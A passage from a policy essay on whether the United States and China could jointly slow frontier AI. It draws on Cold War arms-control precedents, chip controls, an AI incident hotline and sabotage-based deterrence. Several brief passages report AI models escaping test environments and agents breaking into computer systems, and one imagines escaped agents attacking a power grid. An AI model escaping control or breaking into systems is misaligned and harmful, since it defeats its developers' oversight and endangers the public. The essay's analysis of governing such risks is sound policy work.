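Amodei accepts more of this argument than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China alongside the speed limit. He and Trump disagree about how much of the lead the country can safely give up. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets research back 45 days. A company that trained a new frontier model every three months would lose a six-month lead after four such waits, or one year. The real loss might be smaller, since Chinese developers would have less American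 work to learn from.

A law that covers only American companies could therefore allow months of safety work, but not an indefinite slowdown. It could also protect part of America's lead over China, because a company whose best model is stolen immediately loses its whole advantage in that model. Anthropic used its delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Even a government that wants only to stay ahead of China has reason to require companies to secure a model before training its successor.

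### What could Congress do in 2027?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, and some senators want a special committee on AI, Parekh writes. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, but any bill will still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Democrats also disagree about data centres. Some want to freeze construction, while moderates such as Representative Josh Gottheimer want to keep building so that America stays in the lead.

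Congress could pass a narrow law on risk assessments, testing and the disclosure of serious incidents. Trump could present much of it as giving legal force to his own accord, but he would find it harder to sign a law with a mandatory waiting period or a power to block training. Congress could also protect specific kinds of cooperation from antitrust suits, provided a public body approved and supervised the terms. That would answer some of the objections to a general exemption, although most of the Chamber's experts would still prefer agency guidance. Even without new laws, committees can hold hearings and demand documents to learn what the companies have held back and why.

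States can act before Congress does. California's law on safety frameworks is already in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Amodei says his principles are meant for state laws too. California has jurisdiction over both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a waiting period there would cover the two companies that have done most to slow down so far. Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws. Amodei fought a 2025 attempt to override them without a federal replacement, and he wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". If Congress passes a weak law, California may pass a stronger one only if the federal law is written as a floor.

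## Have rivals paused a dangerous technology before?

American law cannot bind China, so slowing AI in both countries would take an agreement between rivals. Rivals have held back before. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty, and in 1974 biologists put off some genetic experiments for seven months because a few colleagues asked them to. But in 1946 the two superpowers failed to put atomic energy under international control. And when the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, it was starting a huge expansion of its secret programme to make them.

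### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In his 1945 *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Henry Stimson warned that an Anglo-American monopoly on the atomic bomb would drive the Soviet Union into "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He guessed that the Soviets would need four to twenty years to learn how to make the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how influential Americans then seriously considered giving up the monopoly.

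In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's nuclear raw materials and do all the work that could lead to weapons. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would be left with most of them if the scheme collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had made his negotiator, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained how a monopoly would make cheating easier to see. If only the authority could lawfully do dangerous work, any country doing it would be giving "an unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not have to judge its intentions. Baruch wanted violations punished swiftly, with no veto for the great powers. The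 United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed little in return. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. He argued that Washington was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue negotiating.

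The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order in his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. They would consider how to ensure compliance only afterward, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" on such terms, as American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* records. Either plan required one side to give up its main advantage while the other could still back out.

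Some Americans thought their country might break the deadlock by stopping first. Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, examined the idea in a secret memo that October and advised against it. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*, Tolman argued that the Soviets would say production was continuing in secret or that the Americans already had plenty of bombs, and that relations would suffer badly if the United States later resumed production. In fact the stockpile was tiny, and Wellerstein adds that the country had no assembled weapons through 1947. The United States would have given up little by halting then, but it could not have proved its sincerity without revealing how weak it was.

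Later that month, Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay spoke privately with a Soviet diplomat, who said his government wanted no outside control at all. According to the Department of Energy, Lindsay concluded that stopping bomb production would in "no way induce the Russians" to accept inspection.

Stalin's papers show that the Soviet position shifted somewhat. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, after the Americans criticised the Soviet position for lacking them. But these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where Stalin had a veto, and Holloway cautions that Stalin may not have wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that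 Stalin would not have given it up, and that he "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then ended any prospect of adopting them. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had paused its bomb programme during the talks. Many American officials saw no urgent need for a deal, since they expected to stay ahead for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called the comparison with Soviet industry "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year.

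Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would probably have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

President Eisenhower suspended American nuclear tests on 31 October 1958, as test-ban talks opened in Geneva, on the understanding that the Soviets would refrain too. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961. It was not based on a treaty and involved no inspectors.

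Both countries stopped testing new designs, but they kept their existing bombs and went on building more. Together they had more than 10,000 by the end of 1959. Even this modest restraint was hard to maintain. Burr and Montford (2003) recount that both Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, faced pressure to resume testing so that the United States could try out small battlefield weapons.

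A nuclear test in the open air is almost impossible to hide, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. American officials worried in 1961 that the Soviets had secretly resumed testing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Soviets insisted on a veto over them. The JFK Library attributes their reluctance partly to fear of spies, who might discover that the Soviet Union had far fewer deliverable weapons than it claimed. The Soviets had also kept secrets to hide their weakness in 1946.

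On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It had carried out three tests by 5 September, when Kennedy ordered the United States to resume underground testing. Khrushchev blamed Western threats over Germany and said that his government had acted "with an aching heart", as Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* reports. Kennedy complained that the Soviets had resumed "after a great deal of preparation", according to Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*.

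Kennedy's complaint shows that the moratorium had stopped explosions but not preparations for them. The United States first responded with a small underground test on 15 September. Its large Pacific series did not begin until April 1962, seven months after the Soviets had resumed. The United States therefore could not respond equally at once, even though it detected the Soviet tests immediately. An AI developer could exploit the same weakness by halting its training runs while it assembled the chips, data and methods for a much larger run.

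The new tests spread radioactive fallout, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says public alarm about it forced governments to negotiate seriously. By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was politically willing to accept, rather than seismic measurements. The two governments never closed the gap, and they disagreed on other points too.

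Instead, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a narrower treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. France and China refused to sign.

The signatories kept to the narrower deal partly because violations would have been obvious and they could still develop weapons under it. They moved their tests underground, but these sometimes leaked radiation. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a 1970 American test called Baneberry opened a long fissure in the Nevada ground and exposed 86 workers to radiation, and some of its fallout drifted into Canada. The treaty reduced contamination but hardly slowed the arms race.

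### The ban on biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required the United States to give them up, and the military destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also abandoned its programme, proposed a treaty under which all other countries would do the same. Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote a history of the Soviet programme, explains in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972.

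Both superpowers had reasons to leave inspection out of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), the Soviets feared that inspectors would be spies, while the Americans doubted that inspectors would find a hidden programme and wanted few limits on their own biological defence work.

A determined government could therefore ignore the ban. When the Soviet Union signed it, the country was starting to expand what FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls by far the largest programme of its kind. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major weapons institute, defected in October 1989, more than 17 years after the signing. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, the civilian organisation that concealed much of the work, followed in 1992, according to CISSM (2019). Even they had seen only part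 of the programme, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

Inspection might not have caught the Soviets either. Much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make biological weapons, so an inspector has to work out what a plant is for. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes the same difficulty in judging whether Russia complies today. Under Baruch's scheme, an inspector would only have had to show that someone outside the authority was running a dangerous plant, whatever its purpose.

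The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from two decades of secret cheating, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's decision is therefore an example of a country safely giving up a weapon that its rival kept. But it would be a poor guide to AI if a secret lead in the technology could disable the other side's deterrent.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA techniques let biologists combine genes from different organisms. By the early 1970s some feared that a microbe carrying a cancer-causing or drug-resistance gene might escape from a laboratory. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists, including James Watson, to discuss the problem. In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked colleagues to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested,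 but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that the moratorium was "universally observed".

Nobody inspected laboratories to enforce the pause. But the field was only a few years old, as Grace notes in a case study. Scientific rivalry might have encouraged cheating, but a biologist who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it and so reveal the violation. A company or army can benefit from a result it keeps secret, so this protection would not apply to them.

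In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California and drew up safety guidelines under which most of the work could resume. The researchers had paused only some experiments, and only for some months, and they knew from the start that this meeting would decide what came next. Eisenhower and Khrushchev had no such arrangement, and neither did the signatories of the 2023 letter that asked AI companies to stop for six months.

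There was also little commercial money to lose. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) finds that safety concerns and commercial hopes were already in tension, but most of the money was still to come. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* reports that Berg doubted in 2008 that such a conference could happen again. It also reports that public interest groups took no part in the original. Excluding them probably made agreement easier, but it let the people who wanted to do the research set the rules.

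### How does AI compare?

| | Who does the work | Commercial value | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Governments | Unclear | Very little of the Soviet programme |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Governments | None | Open-air explosions, but not every underground one |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Governments | None, though similar plants make medicines | Very little |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | Large hopes, little income | Published experiments |
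| Frontier AI, 2026 | Mostly companies | Very high | Data centres, but not what they are computing |

Khrushchev could restart nuclear testing and Kennedy could respond within days because their governments owned the bombs. An American president who agreed to slow AI would have to make private companies obey. Zaidi and Dafoe expected in 2021 that companies would keep advancing the science whatever governments did. That prediction now looks too strong, because the most capable models need enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford. A government can find and regulate a few companies more easily than thousands of laboratories.

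Commercial pressure is a harder problem. No country earned revenue from nuclear tests, and the biologists who paused some of their research in 1974 did not owe billions of dollars, whereas Anthropic now does. Even if the US and Chinese governments wanted a pause, investors and customers in both countries would press them to shorten it.

AI also changes faster than negotiators usually work. The test ban took almost five years to negotiate, and nuclear explosions changed little in that time. ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. Baruch worried that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. The best American and Chinese models are probably only four to nine months apart, so a side that cheated could overtake its rival in less than 12 months.

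AI development is harder to detect than nuclear tests but easier to detect than biological weapons work. Daley notes that outsiders can see data centres and their power supplies. But a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one answering customers' questions, just as a biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant. How well technical monitoring could tell them apart is a separate question. An agreement modelled on the 1963 test ban would limit only the largest and most conspicuous training runs. Research on better algorithms would continue out of sight, as nuclear weapons development did through underground tests.

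Governments also disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb does, and by 1963 scientists could measure fallout. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote that the accident risks of AI were more "subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". The escapes and break-ins of 2026 have made them less theoretical, but nothing has happened on the scale of Hiroshima. Even shared fear isn't enough to produce agreement. In 1946, many people who feared the bomb concluded that the world needed international control, while others concluded that their own country needed the bomb.

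### Would slowing AI be harder than the Cold War treaties?

One expert thinks it could be, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Reuters' *AI is too big to slow in a geopolitical race* (2026) raises the possibility that AI powerful enough to end humanity may already be too powerful to slow down. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

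Daley gives a strategic reason for pessimism, noting that some Cold War agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other was its equal and could destroy it. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra warheads add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The side that is ahead has no reason to let its rival monitor it if it expects a lasting monopoly. Nuclear arms control has also weakened. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes.

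Distrust is a weaker objection. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The 1963 treaty supports part of this. The two superpowers signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and they could rely on what their instruments detected. Today's rivals are also better matched than those of 1946, when only one side had the bomb and the other had nothing comparable to give up. Two countries with similar models could stop the same kind of training on the same day.

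The strongest point against the pessimists is that a developer's own AI may endanger the developer. American nuclear weapons mainly threatened the Soviet Union, so the United States would have gained little safety by giving them up alone. An AI system that escapes control might do its first damage in the country that built it. The two restraints that held best also concerned dangers to the people developing the technology or to their fellow citizens. Fallout fell on the testers' own citizens, and an escaped microbe would probably have infected laboratory staff first. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and both restraints required fairly little sacrifice, which may also explain why they held. But a government that fears its own AI has a reason to slow down that it did not have for limiting its warheads.

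That reason works only on leaders who believe in the danger. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up. Trump has called concerns about AI going rogue a hoax. A president who holds that view will see a pause mainly as an advantage for China.

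## Could the United States and China slow down together?

By December 2026 neither government had proposed slowing AI development. In September they agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks. In November, by the American account, they agreed that people must take part in major military decisions that use AI. They could keep all these promises while training more capable models as fast as possible.

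### What each government says it wants

TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that in September Trump told reporters the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way", because "whoever wins AI, wins". At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

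Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the policy more fully in a speech on 10 November. He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences and would compete for supremacy while cooperating on shared risks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives much of the text. Ten days after the speech, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

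President Xi Jinping talks more about rules than Trump does. In July he called for shared governance and technical standards. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi didn't ask for a joint slowdown, though he sounds much readier for one than Trump does. A country can favour human control and still want its own laboratories to catch up quickly. Common rules also suit a country in second place, since they would restrict the leader too.

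### The state visit and the hotline

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh among the results, after trade and drug enforcement. The governments established an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

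*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the White House's version alongside the Chinese one. The two are almost identical, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", or SI. The Trump administration now uses this term for AI in general, so the hotline is not limited to machines that surpass people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to the term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

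The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first session took place during the eighth round of economic and trade talks, shortly before the visit. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, so this session was the first under the trade mechanism but not the first overall. The trade setting helps because trade officials meet often and know how to strike bargains. But it also puts AI safety next to tariffs and chip sales, and either government could hold up the safety talks to win concessions on other issues.

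| Agreement | What the governments have announced | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Each side can alert the other to serious incidents | Who staffs it, which incidents count, and what happens after an alert |
| AI dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits, and, according to Bessent, on how to test models before release | Whether it can produce binding rules |
| Military crisis communication | A memorandum, as soon as possible | When, and whether it will cover AI |
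| People in military decisions | According to Bessent, no major operation without a person involved | What "major" means, and how anyone would check |

The gaps in the first row remained on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the public statements. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions a future "action plan" for relations between the two countries, but it doesn't mention the agreement on military decisions or any session of the AI dialogue, which was due that month. The source for the agreement is a television interview with Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he describes it, the agreement is much weaker than the ban on autonomous weapons that Leo XIV wants, because a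 drone could still choose its own target in any operation that nobody considered major. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

A hotline could still prevent a disaster. Suppose AI agents escape from an American laboratory and break into the computers of a Chinese power company. Engineers in China see an attack from American servers and may take it for the first move in a war. If an American official calls within the hour, explains that it is an accident and supplies the technical details needed to block the agents, the Chinese government has a reason to wait. But the laboratory must first notice the escape and tell the American government. The American official must also be willing to admit that an American model is powerful and out of control. And the Chinese official has to believe the explanation, even though an attacker would have good reason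 to give the same one.

### Why did China call the slowdown a "Cold War" idea?

China's government responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. According to TechRadar, it dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

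Amodei's essay helps explain Guo's complaint. Amodei warned that it would be gravely dangerous for Americans and everyone else if China took the lead in AI. His plan brought in authoritarian states last, so China would join an arrangement that others had designed partly out of fear of China. He also wanted tighter controls on the chips that Chinese developers need. Western governments coordinated their restrictions on technology exports to communist countries, including China, during the Cold War, and a Chinese official could reasonably see a resemblance.

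The complaint is also partly self-interested, since a government that plans to catch up has reason to discredit a proposal to stop, whoever makes it. Guo did not say that AI is safe, or that China would refuse limits it had helped to write. Two months later, Xi asked Trump to coordinate on safety. China therefore seems to object mainly to who sets the terms and who stays ahead, though nobody has tested this by offering China better terms.

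### Would chip controls help a pause or prevent one?

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best, was still the most powerful chip Chinese buyers could get a licence for. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to advanced chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to test the thaw between the two countries.

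Amodei wants to both keep such controls and coordinate with China. The argument for combining them is that controls would let American companies pause for longer before Chinese developers caught up. If American companies stopped while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-month lead would last six months. If new controls cut Chinese progress to three-quarters of its usual speed, the lead would last eight months, and at half speed it would last a year. Only new controls would add this time, because today's gap of roughly four to nine months already reflects the existing ones. New controls would also take effect slowly, because they would not affect chips that Chinese companies already own.

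Controls might also give China a reason to negotiate. A government that expects to win a race has little interest in stopping it, and a shortage of chips makes China less likely to win. In this view, the United States should offer a pause while it has the advantage, because China would otherwise refuse.

The case against is that, under the same controls, an equal pause widens the American lead. Suppose American developers have ten units of computing power and Chinese developers have two. Both stop training for a year but keep installing chips. If the American stock doubles and the Chinese stock grows by a quarter, the ratio rises from 5:1 to 8:1 by the time training resumes. A Chinese negotiator who foresaw this would ask for a limit on chips as well as training, or an end to the controls. The same difficulty appears in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, where, over a range of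 moderate danger, a state that is clearly behind keeps racing even when the leader pauses.

I think the case for controls is stronger than the case against them if the aim is to let American companies slow down alone, but weaker if the aim is a joint pause. Amodei has both aims, which is why his plan looks self-serving to people in Beijing even though it looks generous to people in San Francisco.

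The United States could relax its controls in stages in exchange for China accepting limits and inspection. As with the Baruch Plan, one side would have to give something up first. If China expelled the inspectors, which it could do in a day, the United States could not take back the chips it had already sold. Rented computing power would suit such a bargain better, although the November rules move in the opposite direction. The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer immediately and can see roughly how much computing the customer uses.

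The controls may also lose their bargaining value over time. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". The United States can wait before offering a trade if he is right, but if he is wrong, it will be offering chips China no longer needs, and American officials will find China's own chips harder to count.

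### Does racing make the world safer?

Trump and Bessent defend a policy of staying ahead. Its supporters can argue that somebody will build very powerful AI, that a democracy would use it better than a dictatorship, and that a country with the best models can defend itself against other countries. They can add that a lead allows some caution, while a country in second place has to accept whatever the leading country decides.

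The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that doesn't depend on who wins the race. It appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of five papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments cannot tell how capable their rivals are and may miscalculate. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give both sides similar expectations. She also thinks AGI could help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

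Miles Brundage argues the opposite in the same collection. He sees the speed of the race as the danger, because rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, which does more harm as AI becomes more capable. He forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers.

Events in the fifteen months since those papers have supported Brundage's argument more than Kreps's. AI progress sped up in 2026 but did not bring the clarity Kreps hoped for. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models inside the company, and models from several developers escaped their test environments. Kreps could reply that she had asked for an open race as well as a fast one, but developers in a close race have good reasons to hide their progress, so it is hard to see who would make the race open.

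The case for a democratic lead also assumes that the leader stays in control of its AI. Bessent's worry about cyberattacks is reasonable, but OpenAI's own agents carried out the most alarming break-in of the summer.

### Why arms control fits AI badly

Contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection broadly agree that traditional arms control does not suit AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the most detailed explanation, writing that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has fairly narrow uses and needs plants that outsiders can observe, whereas AI runs through the whole economy, and a military system may be the same as a civilian one. Inspectors checking an agreement would therefore have to look so deeply into a country's industry and armed forces that they would learn its secrets, which few governments would allow.

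Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognisable rather than limiting AI in general. Their "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety procedures, and exclude anyone who didn't follow them. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for certified systems and help with compliance costs, and a company that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets.

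Labeling military AI systems could make an accidental war less likely, because each army would know which of its opponent's systems were weapons. But it would do very little to slow the development of more capable AI. The models that frighten Amodei and many of his employees are general-purpose systems inside commercial laboratories, and even perfect labeling of military systems would not affect them.

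The dead zone is also less of an obstacle to a pause than to a weapons treaty. If an agreement limited every very large training run, inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for military or civilian use. Baruch's scheme had the same advantage. But the limit would affect a large part of both economies, and inspectors would still need access to places where governments and companies keep secrets.

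### Threatening to disable a rival's project

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, doubt that voluntary pauses can end the race. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an alternative form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

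The reasoning is that a state has a motive to sabotage a rival that is rushing to build AI that would dominate everyone else. If the rival succeeds, it will have power over that state, and if it loses control of its AI, that state is in danger anyway. Sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to a physical attack on a data centre. A rival that expects this has no reason to start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the United States and China are already in this position.

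The threat of sabotage works only if each government can see what the other is building, both know which projects would provoke an attack, and each believes the other would carry out its threat. An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and thinks sabotage has an 80% chance of preventing it. If it rates the expected harm from attacking at 20, mostly because an attack might start a war, attacking makes sense once it thinks the project is more than 25% likely to bring dominance. If it rates that harm at 90, attacking never makes sense, and the rival can ignore the threat. If the attack can be covert and the expected harm is only 4, attacking makes sense above a 5% chance of dominance, and almost any ambitious laboratory becomes a target.

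The decision depends on what leaders believe, which is Karl Mueller's main point in the RAND and Perry World House papers. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never test such a complicated plan and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, the most extreme reason for sabotage is mistaken. But a frightened president might still believe it, and Brundage warns that a state that thought its deterrent was about to fail could feel compelled to strike first.

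There is also no clear threshold to enforce. A nuclear test either happens or it doesn't, but AI improves in many small steps, some of which are research ideas that no satellite can photograph. A government might learn of a breakthrough only after its rival had started to use it. If a training run fails, its owner may not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. Mueller notes that this attribution problem weakens any threat to retaliate for a covert attack. The same problem could lead a country to retaliate for an attack that never happened.

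Deterrence by sabotage also requires data centres to stay vulnerable, and their owners will try to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want developers to guard their models much better against theft by terrorists, and many of the same precautions would keep out saboteurs from a rival state. A government that feared an attack could hide its computers or spread them among many sites, which would make any later agreement to slow down much harder to check.

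Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of this danger. They recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and give each other some view into them. These are sensible precautions, but they require a lot of cooperation. If two governments had agreed which projects were intolerable and opened their data centres to each other, they would already have most of what they needed for a negotiated limit. The threat of sabotage might then help enforce that limit. Without such an agreement, I expect the threat to produce more secrecy than restraint.

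Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would deter only a bid for dominance. The same strategy recommends that states compete by adopting AI in their economies and armed forces and by making their own chips, so both countries would presumably keep improving their models until they came close to what would count as such a bid.

### Do small agreements lead to a slowdown?

Governments can cooperate on a hotline or on testing methods without trusting each other much. If one side fails to report an incident, the other is no worse off than before the agreement. A government that shares a good test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon reveals very little about its own best model, and it benefits if the other side uses the test.

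These agreements could prepare the way for a slowdown. To run the hotline, officials will have to decide what counts as a serious incident. Shared tests might later supply the conditions for a pause. For instance, both countries could agree to stop when any model shows a particular ability, although Anthropic found it hard to draw firm conclusions from its own tests. Most importantly, warnings about real accidents could change a government's estimate of the danger. A leader who believes that only careless foreign developers lose control of AI has no reason to slow down, but a few frank calls about near misses might change that belief.

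These measures could also take the place of a slowdown. When Trump agreed to the hotline in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The governments seem to have chosen these measures because they do not affect the AI race, and a president asked what he has done about AI risk can now point to them.

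The Cold War supports both views. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later, but they kept building nuclear weapons for decades. It is hard to say how much the hotline contributed even to the test ban.

The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the state visit, says in the rest of its title that readers should not count the two leaders out either. That still seems about right. Nothing they have agreed so far slows any laboratory, but a serious accident could quickly change their minds. They would then lose less time if their officials already knew each other and had a working telephone line and a common set of tests. The September agreements might be worth having for that reason alone, provided the governments staff the channel.

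### Other countries and open-weight models

The United States and China have the strongest AI developers, and few other countries could afford to train a frontier model soon. But a company could escape the limits of a pact between the two by moving its training to a data centre in a third country. American officials already restrict overseas data centres because of a similar worry. A joint slowdown would need the host countries to apply the same limits, and Taiwan's cooperation would matter more than most because the most advanced chips are made there.

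The two powers could offer other countries something in return, such as access to chips and the best existing models, or exclude those that refused, as in Vaynman and Volpe's cartel. Exclusion might work, but it would leave two governments and a handful of companies in charge of a technology that everyone uses, which is close to what Leo XIV objects to. Xi has called for international rules, but Trump opposes global regulation, so it would be awkward for him to demand that other countries obey a limit he had negotiated.

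Open-weight models are a more immediate problem, because their release is irreversible. Suppose the United States and China paused work on the most capable models for a year but let developers of weaker ones continue. The best open models are months behind the best closed ones, so by the end of the year anyone with enough hardware might be able to run a model as capable as the paused ones, without its maker's safeguards. To keep existing dangers from spreading during a pause, an agreement would have to limit not just training but also the release of weights above some level of capability.

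A ban on releasing strong open models would hurt China more, because Chinese developers have won users around the world by giving models away, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed ones. Chinese officials could say the ban protects American sales and is another attempt to keep their country in second place. A narrower rule covering only dangerous models might be easier to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that every state has an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, as the nuclear powers did with bomb materials. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods and both found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, neither government would gain by letting its developer publish the weights.

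## How would each side know that the other had slowed?

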